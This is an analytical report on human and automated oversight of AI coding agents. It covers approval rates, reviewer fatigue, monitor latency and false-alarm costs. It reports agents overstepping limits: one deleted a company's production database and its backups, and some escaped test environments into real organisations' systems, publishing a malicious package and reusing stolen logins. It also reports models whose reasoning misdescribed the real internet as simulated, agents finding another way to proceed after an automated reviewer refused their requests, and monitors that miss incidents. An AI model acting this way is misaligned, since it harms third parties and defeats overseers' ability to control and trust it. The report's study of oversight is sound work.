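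Forced delays have weaker support. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. But in their own experiment, only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay said they had used it productively, for example to reread the instructions. People also rated slower answers as more thoughtful, so a delay could increase their trust in a bad answer. Watching the agent live is more demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), it helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it narrowed their attention and was mentally tiring.

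The evidence for seeding work with test cases is better, at least for images. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the images were test cases with known answers, and people received immediate feedback on them. When half of the test cases were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

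Some participants gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers also used the test cases to work out how far people underestimated the danger, and corrected their judgments afterwards. With this correction and nine judgments per image, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms, whereas simple votes by nine people missed 28%.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mixing known-bad outputs into approval requests in the same way, but gives no test results. If a third of the requests were test cases, reviewers would have a third less time for real ones. Few companies could afford nine reviewers for each action.

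Risk-based sampling sends reviewers only the actions that seem dangerous. It performed better in Turan's simulation because it gave a tired reviewer less to check. In one version of Yan's experiment, which used real people, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18 actions. The difference could be chance, but fewer prompts clearly did not make people much more careful. The session took only minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

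### Less human reading, more cancers found

The best evidence for risk-based review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

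Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse. In interim results, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

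These figures imply that fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. Even without AI, trained radiologists found about three quarters of these rare cases, so the students' poor results are not inevitable. The AI also picked out the suspicious scans, which gave the second reader a set with a higher share of cancers and may have made the cancers easier to spot. The trial did not test that explanation.

The researchers could count missed cancers in both groups because a cancer that radiologists miss often causes symptoms before the next screening. Agent review mostly lacks this kind of evidence, since a bad approval may never come to light. People also disagree about which actions are risky. When Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions, their agreement scored only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

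The task also stayed the same for years. Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the final results came out in 2026. An agent may get a new model and new tools every few months, so the results of a trial that long would apply to a system no longer in use. Tumours also do not adapt to the screening system, but an attacker who learns which actions go unread can disguise an attack as one of them. Radiologists read scans after the patient has gone home, when no machine is about to act on the result within seconds.

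Every scan also still had at least one radiologist reading it. The 44% cut took the average from two readings per scan to about 1.1, so roughly one scan in eight had a second reader. Most companies would start with only one reviewer per action, so to save the same share of work they would have to leave almost half of the actions unreviewed.

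## Usage records and incidents from deployed agents

Most of what coding agents do already goes unreviewed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of these actions in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit its own project and run local commands without asking. In manual mode, only the other 720 would have gone to a person for approval.

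Usage records come mainly from the companies that sell the agents. They cover more real work than any experiment can. But a log entry that someone clicked "approve" does not show whether they read the request, and users choose how closely to supervise an agent.

### Approvals

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they do object when they notice something they dislike. Some of them probably reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different one.

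Stronger evidence comes from a test in which a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of these rules cover every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write a Python program and run it. Trębacz and colleagues found rules like this among a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts switched off.

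Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the 720 requests to a second agent, which approved 713 in the sample and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Because only those three requests reached a person, *f*, the share of steps that go to a person in the staffing formula *R* = *Nfr*/*T*, falls from 7.2% to 0.03%. The example company with 100 agents and two-minute reviews would need 72 reviewers in manual mode, but less than a third of one reviewer's time with Auto-review. If a fast chip then cut each step from 12 seconds to 4.3, the company would need about 200 reviewers in manual mode and about 0.8 of one reviewer's time with Auto-review.

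Changing the approval setting therefore changes the demand for reviewers about 240-fold, while the fast chip changes it 2.8-fold. The exact ratio depends on how a company configures its sandbox, but the gap is wide enough that approval settings have probably affected how much people review far more than chips have.

It is harder to tell from the logs whether less human approval led to more harm. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier approves actions instead. These figures don't show how common harm was across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they ran longer, serious harm would have been equally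 common in both modes. Users also chose the mode themselves and may have based that choice on the risk of the job.

### How supervision changes with experience

In its February study, Anthropic found that newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

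Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Users who no longer approve each action have to catch mistakes later, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals that users previously made at the approval prompt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the logs don't show whether the user was watching.

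Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Faster inference would probably prevent some interruptions caused by slowness, so a lower interruption rate on a fast service would not by itself mean people had stopped paying attention.

Humans seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

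### Longer runs and more agents at once

The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before February 2026, but the longest turns became longer. In early autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though this figure then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause.

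The duration of a turn is a poor measure of an agent's independence when the agent's speed changes. On a service that writes 2.5 times as fast, a 45-minute turn could shrink to 18 minutes with the same actions in it. The agent would appear less autonomous by this measure, even though its supervisor would have less time for each action. Counting the actions between human contacts would avoid this problem.

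In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined the use of Codex up to June 2026. Most of them work for OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors.

| | Individual users | Users in organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
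| Recent growth in daily running time at the 99th percentile | about 50% | about 25% | 88% |

At some point in the week, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had at least five agents working at the same time. Someone dividing their attention equally among five agents could give each one 12 minutes an hour. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock.

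These measures also depend on the model's speed. Johnston and colleagues count two agents as concurrent only if their work overlaps for at least 30 seconds, so a faster model could lower the count without anyone delegating less. Running time has a similar weakness, because a faster agent finishes the same job sooner.

Users are also giving agents larger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Anyone who reviews such a task only at the end has to check a day's worth of work at once.

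Independent records are much smaller. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions by open-source developers, whose creators found that users often corrected the agents.

### What faster services changed

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a small coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI says the speed helps supervision because users can interrupt or redirect the model as it works. Users can do this over a session but not within a single step, because the median Codex step in the data from Zhu and colleagues has 184 tokens, which this model would write in less than a fifth of a second, faster than most people can react. In practice, the user sees each result almost at once and corrects the next step, which works well for edits to a saved file.

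OpenAI also tuned the model to make small edits and to skip tests unless the user asks for them. In the auth.ts example, the agent ran the tests before and after its change. Skipping them shortens the run, but the user loses a check on the code and a natural pause to read it. This is a product decision, not a property of the chip, though a one-minute test suite is much more noticeable when the model finishes its edit in a second.

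OpenAI expects to combine this live style of work with background agents, so a user could work closely with one fast agent while others do longer jobs or try many approaches in parallel. The user would then probably supervise the fast agent closely and check the others only when they report back.

Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for Claude Code users, recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick iteration, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. If users follow this advice, the fastest agents will be the ones that people are watching, much as Thompson predicted. The price, $80 per million output tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, also discourages using fast mode for long tasks. Companies have to switch it on before their staff can use it, and an administrator can make every session start with it off.

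None of these records isolates the effect of speed. While the services were getting faster, the models also improved, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and in August Anthropic began to replace manual approval as the default. Anthropic acknowledges in the February study that it can measure only the net result of such changes. A rise in unattended work could come from faster output, better models, users' growing trust or a new default setting.

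The companies could learn more from data they probably already hold. According to Cerebras (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights and reasoning settings on the fast Cerebras service as on the standard one. Claude's fast mode also uses an unchanged model. Comparing the same users at both speeds would therefore remove any difference in the model's ability. But people choose fast mode for particular kinds of work, which would bias a simple comparison.

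Anthropic's usage limits offer a way to test whether an agent's speed affects how people oversee it. When someone exceeds the limit for fast mode, the session drops to standard speed and later returns to fast mode automatically, so the speed changes in the middle of a task without the user choosing it. If people interrupted the agent or approved its actions differently just before and just after the switch, speed would be the most likely cause. The result would apply mainly to heavy users, who also see an icon when the speed changes.

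The fastest services may be the hardest to study. OpenAI launched its Ultrafast mode first for developers who build their own products on its models, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Anthropic cannot reliably group requests from such customers into sessions, and OpenAI may well have the same difficulty.

### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which held customers' live records. Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds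 and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had publicly contacted the head of Railway, the company that hosted the database. More than 30 hours after it, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people arrived that Saturday to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway eventually recovered the database.

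People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

Slower inference would hardly have helped, because nobody was watching the agent and, even at a tenth of the speed, it would have needed at most 90 seconds. The 48-hour delay would have given Crane nearly two days, whatever chip the agent ran on.

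### Intrusions that took days or months to trace

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is one action every 22 seconds on average, compared with one every 12 seconds for the illustrative agent, although the actions probably came in bursts. The attackers' advantage was being able to work day and night, in many places at once.

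Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the attack, and that AI agents then analysed the log within hours. Identifying who was responsible took longer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing its source, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were behind it. Eight days passed between the attacking agents' last recorded action and this public announcement, though OpenAI may have known earlier.

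The announcement led Anthropic to search its own security tests. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

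In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository's automated security removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it, and the model had used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A person who first saw the package when it appeared would have had less than an hour to prevent this. But Anthropic reported in September that the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone following this one from the start would probably have had time to step in.

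Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed such tests only afterwards, using automated checks on a sample of the records. It has since added a classifier that blocks suspicious actions in real time, ends the run and alerts a person.

Searching records afterwards can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and the company learned only in August of a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At two minutes each, those reviews would have taken a person about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work. Cheap inference made a search on this scale possible, but the search came months too late to stop any of the intrusions.

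Anthropic says it initially misinterpreted the records partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In July, it largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the real internet as part of the simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real.

These cases provide little evidence that faster chips caused the oversight failures. PocketOS had no delay before a destructive action, and Anthropic had no live monitoring of runs that lasted many hours. But all of these incidents happened before August 2026, when frontier models first became available at several hundred tokens a second, so they cannot yet show what happens when such models run that fast without supervision.

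### What automated trading adds

Stock markets have much longer experience with software that acts faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, began sending unintended orders when the market opened. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Losses averaged roughly $10 million a minute, so a two-minute review would have cost about $20 million.

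Knight's systems sent 97 automated emails about the fault between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. People were available to intervene, but they did not understand the fault well enough to choose the right action.

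The American market access rule, which the Commission adopted in 2010, already covered this kind of failure. It requires brokers to use automated checks that reject orders before they reach an exchange if the orders would exceed credit or capital limits, or if their price or size looks like a mistake. The account that collected Knight's stray positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to automated controls on the firm's overall exposure, so enforcing the limit depended on somebody noticing a breach.

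EU rules that have applied since January 2018 are more specific and require trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges in the United States and the EU can also halt trading when prices move too far.

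For agents, the most useful feature of these checks is that an order has to pass them before it leaves the firm, whichever program wrote it and however quickly. Railway's 48-hour delay works similarly, because it applies to the deletion itself and doesn't rely on the agent following its instructions. Login credentials that allow only the task at hand have the same advantage. The credential that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file was meant for managing web addresses, but it also let the agent delete storage.

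The content of the rules is harder to transfer. Every trading order specifies a security, a direction, a quantity and usually a price, so a program can check it against numerical limits. An agent's actions have no common form. A command to delete a test volume and one to delete a production database can differ by a single identifier. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a file was dangerous to send because of how the agent had made it, and no limit on the size or number of files would have detected that.

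Mistakes in trading are also easier to limit afterwards than mistakes by agents. A firm can usually sell shares it bought by accident, at a loss it can calculate, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential file once a stranger has read it. Cancelling orders leaves a firm with the trades it has already made, whereas stopping an agent halfway through reorganising a database could leave the database unusable. Orders also reach the market through a limited number of brokers and exchanges, while agents act through thousands of separate services, most of which have no common rules for what to check.

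Numerical limits still suit some agent actions, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. A limit of five emails an hour would prevent a faulty agent from sending a sixth within the hour, however fast its chip.

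## Tests of automated monitors

A program can easily limit an agent to five emails an hour, but deciding whether a particular email should be sent requires some understanding of the task. Companies increasingly leave that judgment to automated monitors. The hardware that speeds up agents could also speed up these checks, but published tests cover the speed of monitors much better than their accuracy.

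### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitors are small classifiers, models that read a piece of text and return a label. A classifier might look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Decision models are newer and larger. Cloudflare's open-source Clef, for example, has 27 billion weights. These models also return a single verdict instead of text, but with a probability attached. The operator chooses how high the probability of danger must be before the software blocks an action.

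Other monitors are full language models that read the agent's record. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. A monitor like this can follow a chain of events. In the example from Hossain and colleagues, a model that read the whole session could notice that the agent had copied full invoice rows into report.csv, while a classifier that saw only the request to send the file would find nothing wrong.

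A third kind of monitor reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate this activity into readable text, and has found internal thoughts in Claude that never appear in its output, which a monitor that reads only the transcript would miss. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also need access to the model's internal activity, so a security firm that checks its customers' traffic to someone else's model has to work from the text.

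A classifier does almost all its work in prefill. But a monitor that reasons at length before giving a verdict, or that translates a model's internal activity into sentences, can benefit from the same decode hardware as the agent.

### Before the action or after it

Holding an action until a monitor has approved it gives the best protection, because a harmful deletion never runs, but each check slows the agent. The illustrative agent takes 12 seconds per step on an ordinary chip and 4.3 on a fast one, so a half-second check adds 4% to each step on the ordinary chip and 12% on the fast one. If the monitor also moves to faster hardware and each check takes 0.05 seconds, the delay on the fast chip falls to about 1%. Buying fast chips only for its agents therefore gives a company a reason to drop the checks.

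The monitor can instead work alongside the agent and stop it if something looks wrong. This doesn't delay the agent, but the agent may have taken more steps before the monitor finishes its check. Fronset's *Budget LLM Latency on the 90th Percentile, Not the Median* gives times for 863,807 language-model calls in the company's benchmark. The median call took 5.4 seconds, and one in ten took more than 50. In 50 seconds, the illustrative agent completes four more steps on the ordinary chip and 11 on the fast one. Most of Fronset's calls were not security checks, but a monitor that called a model in the same way could have similar delays.

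Stopping the agent at that point may also disrupt other work. Hart (2026) reports in *Groq 3 LPX Cuts AI Threat Detection 20x Faster* that CrowdStrike, an American security company, offers a kill switch that ends one agent's run without halting the workflows that depend on it. Ending the run limits further damage but does not reverse the steps the agent has already taken.

Reviewing a session after it ends is the cheapest option. The monitor can wait for a large batch on slow hardware, and it reads the record only once. Suppose a session has 200 steps and each adds 700 tokens. By the end, the record is 140,000 tokens long, close to the median request in AgentX. A single review reads those 140,000 tokens, while a monitor that reread the whole history at every step would read

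700 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 14 million tokens

or about 100 times as many. A KV cache avoids most of the rereading, but then the operator has to keep the monitor's cache in memory for the whole session, next to the agent's own. The monitor could save that memory by checking only the newest action, at the risk of approving report.csv.

Late review cannot prevent irreversible harm. A monitor that waited until the end of a session would have been too late to protect PocketOS's database or prevent the intrusions in Anthropic's security tests. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that agents in one of its own security evaluations had exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest evaluations of this kind and, before resuming them, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run (AISI, *Building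 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Nvidia's security benchmarks

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia published the most direct evidence so far that a specialised inference chip can speed up monitors. NVIDIA (2026) describes an "agent watchdog" that would check every message from a user, every exchange with an outside model and every tool call before it runs. The watchdog would make tens or hundreds of decisions in a session, and each could delay the agent. Nvidia's engineers measured how quickly Groq 3 LPX, a rack that keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, could make such decisions.

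| Model making the decision | Latency on LPX relative to the comparison hardware |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, a general language model | 11 times lower at the median, 26 times lower at the 95th percentile |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier | about 17 times lower |
| Clef 27B, a decision model | about 30 times lower, with 8,000 and 16,000 tokens of context |

Only the slowest 5% of requests take longer than the 95th percentile time. On LPX, this time was within 2% of the median because the compiler fixes the timing of every operation in advance. If that also held in the Gemma test, the 95th percentile on the comparison hardware was about 2.4 times the median (26 × 1.02 ÷ 11). An agent that needs hundreds of decisions will encounter many slow ones, so consistent timing is valuable apart from speed.

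In an illustrative session with 200 checks of half a second each, the agent waits 100 seconds in total. At a latency 11 times lower, it waits about 9 seconds. If the old hardware had the slow tail just described, ten of the 200 checks would take at least 1.2 seconds each, which would add at least seven seconds to the total. On LPX, the tail would add almost nothing.

Half a second per check is optimistic for a general model on an ordinary commercial service. Fronset's *Sizing LLM Latency Budgets* gives a median of 3.6 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 to score one piece of generated text, and at that speed 200 checks would take 12 minutes. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite took a median of 1.6 seconds on a short classification job, but more than 27 seconds one time in ten. With 200 such checks, the slowest 20 alone would take at least nine minutes. Some of the delay probably comes from networks and from sharing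 machines with other customers, so a company could reduce it by using a dedicated machine of any kind.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison hardware, which Nvidia describes as "common hardware setups used in the cybersecurity industry" and, in its press release, as "existing systems". Either phrase could cover an old or cheap GPU, so the results don't establish how LPX compares with Nvidia's own current GPUs. By the method used earlier, a B200 could in theory read 8,000 tokens with a 31-billion-weight model in about 0.11 seconds. A check that took half a second could then become four or five times as fast on a single conventional chip.

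Faster memory can't account for most of the gain on inputs of several thousand tokens, because arithmetic speed limits prefill. The gain more likely comes from the amount of hardware, since an LPX rack can use as many as 256 chips on one request. Anyone choosing between the two systems would need to know the cost per check as well as the latency.

Even so, these results weaken the expectation that a chip sold for decode would mostly help agents. LPX also seems to be very quick at short decisions with almost no output. It may do less well on long inputs, because the computation needed for prefill grows faster than the length of the input. Clef's longest context in these tests was 16,000 tokens, about a ninth of the median request in AgentX.

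The figures come from an AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, but the engineers' own introduction gives a speedup of "up to 20x", which is lower than the summary's figure for Clef. Nvidia says CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI have seen gains of up to 20 times. CrowdStrike, at least, is still evaluating the hardware, and Hart notes that nobody has published an independent benchmark of its configuration.

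Nvidia's latency figures don't measure accuracy. A monitor that misses half of all attacks will still miss them when it runs 11 times as fast. A company could use the extra speed to improve accuracy, for example by keeping the half-second delay and running a larger model or several different models in that time, but the latency figures don't show how many more attacks this would catch.

Hart argues that a delay of even a few hundred milliseconds gives an attacker a meaningful opening, and cites a case in which an intruder began to spread through a network 27 seconds after getting in. That case is a good reason to prefer an automated monitor to a person who needs two minutes, but a weaker reason to buy faster chips for the monitor, because a half-second check would already finish long before 27 seconds had passed. If the agent has to wait for approval, a slow check leaves no opening, but the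 lost working time might lead a company to check fewer actions.

### What companies do with the flags

OpenAI has described a monitoring system for the coding agents it uses internally. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the system covers the company's standard internal deployments and runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model. After a session ends, the monitor reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

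Another news report, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, calls the system "real-time" and says it reviews tens of millions of interactions. This conflicts with Tarre's account of the timing, which is more specific. If Tarre is right, the system can help OpenAI detect misbehaviour and fix its cause, but it cannot stop the session in which the misbehaviour happened. Auto-review, the second agent that approves or refuses Codex's requests, does hold actions back until it has checked them. OpenAI can therefore use the slower system to look for patterns that a single request would not show.

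To estimate how many cases a monitor missed, a company has to plant known bad behaviour in the records or search them again by another method, because the number of cases flagged does not show this. Anthropic, for example, found that its first search for intrusions had missed one. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, partly because the techniques are so new.

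### False alarms at high volume

When harmful actions are rare, nearly all the actions an automated monitor flags can be harmless, even if it classifies more than 99% of actions correctly. Accurate human reviewers have the same problem.

Suppose a company runs 5,000 agent sessions a day with 200 checks in each, which makes a million checks. One action in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are real is

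*hb* ÷ (*hb* + *q*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *q* the share of harmless actions it flags. With these numbers, the monitor raises 90 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Only one flag in 57 is real. At two minutes each, the day's flags take 170 hours to investigate, or full shifts for about 21 people.

The average session has one false alarm, and about 63% of sessions have at least one. If each check takes half a second and the agent has to wait two minutes for a person to clear each false alarm, the average session loses 100 seconds to checks and about 120 to false alarms. An 11-fold speedup of the monitor cuts the total from 220 seconds to 129, or by about 40%. The rest of the delay would shrink only if the monitor were more accurate or people responded faster.

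The company could raise the monitor's threshold. If that cut the false-flag rate to 0.05% and the share of harmful actions caught to 70%, people would have only about 570 flags a day to investigate, but 30 harmful actions a day would get through instead of 10.

A second check is usually a better option. The first monitor flags only about half a percent of actions, so a second model that checks only those flags could cost almost 200 times as much per check before it doubled the monitoring bill. Suppose the second model clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real alarms. Each day, about 335 flags would remain, which would take 11 hours to investigate, and 14 or 15 harmful actions would get through. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the second model flagged the same harmless commands, most of the 5,000 false alarms would still reach a person.

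### Whether cheap inference pays for its own oversight

Optimists can point out that whatever makes agents cheaper also makes monitors cheaper. If monitoring costs 5% of what a company spends on its agents and the price of all tokens falls 13-fold, that share stays the same. The company could then run 13 times as many agents and check every action for the same money as before.

The ratio may not hold exactly. Agents that work overnight can share large batches on cheap hardware, but a monitor that blocks actions has to answer at once, so its tokens may stay more expensive. The monitor may also need to be a frontier model to follow what a frontier agent is doing. Roodman's 13-fold annual fall in price is for a fixed level of performance, so a company that upgrades its monitor with every new agent won't get the full saving. But a check that only needs to recognise a dangerous command can use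 the same small model for years while its price falls sharply.

The larger difficulty is that human labour does not get 13 times cheaper. The table continues the illustrative example, in which agent tokens initially cost $10 per session and investigators cost $50 an hour. The last two columns show the company after the price fall, when it runs 13 times as many sessions. In the last column, the second check costs 20 times as much as the first.

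| Per day | Before the price fall | After, with one check | After, with two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' tokens | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Automated monitoring | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,750 |
| People investigating flags | $8,500 | $110,500 | $7,300 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 130 | about 190 |

With one check, investigation grows from 14% of total spending to 68%. A manager would probably not pay that, and might raise the threshold or leave flags unread. With two checks, the company spends less on people than it did before the price fall, even with 13 times as many sessions. Cheap inference can therefore offset the added workload if extra checks reduce false alarms at least as fast as the number of agents grows.

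Even if the rate of missed harmful actions stays constant, 13 times as many sessions produce 13 times as many misses, and the second check adds some more. To get back to 10 misses a day, the two-check system would have to let through about 0.8% of harmful actions instead of 14.5%. A company might accept more misses if its agents also did 13 times as much useful work, but someone whose data an agent deletes has less reason to accept them.

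The investigators' workload could also grow in ways the table doesn't cover. Two minutes is enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but a real incident can take days, even when AI agents search the logs. Faster chips shorten the search much more than the rest of the work, because people still have to decide what happened, contact the affected organisations and change the systems.

### When the evidence gets weaker

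All these calculations treat the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it will stay fixed. The AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, tests frontier models before release and has tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without action, so the December results are partly a check on its own forecast.

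Faster hardware does not directly address this finding, because it concerns the models' behaviour. If an agent's reasoning text no longer reflects how it chose an action, a monitor could read the text repeatedly and still lack the evidence it needs. Repeated checks reduce random errors, but they do little to detect a fault that does not appear in the record. Readings of the model's internal activity might recover some of the missing evidence, so their current unreliability matters more than their cost.

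Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Verma also argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, which is too strong for some kinds of harm. Railway's 48-hour delay protects a deleted database even if no monitor flags the deletion, as long as the customer notices within two days. Such a delay does not help when an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, which the customer may never notice.

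## Theories of how spending on deployment changes compute governance

Scholars disagree about how well controls on training will work as developers spend more on running their models. Much of the disagreement is about how much computation training and running models each take, and how far one can replace the other.

### The cost of training and the cost of use

A model performs about two operations per active weight for every token it reads or writes. Training also has to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. With *N* for the number of active weights and *D* for the number of training tokens, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give these approximations:

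Training = 6*ND* operations

Inference = 2*N* operations per token

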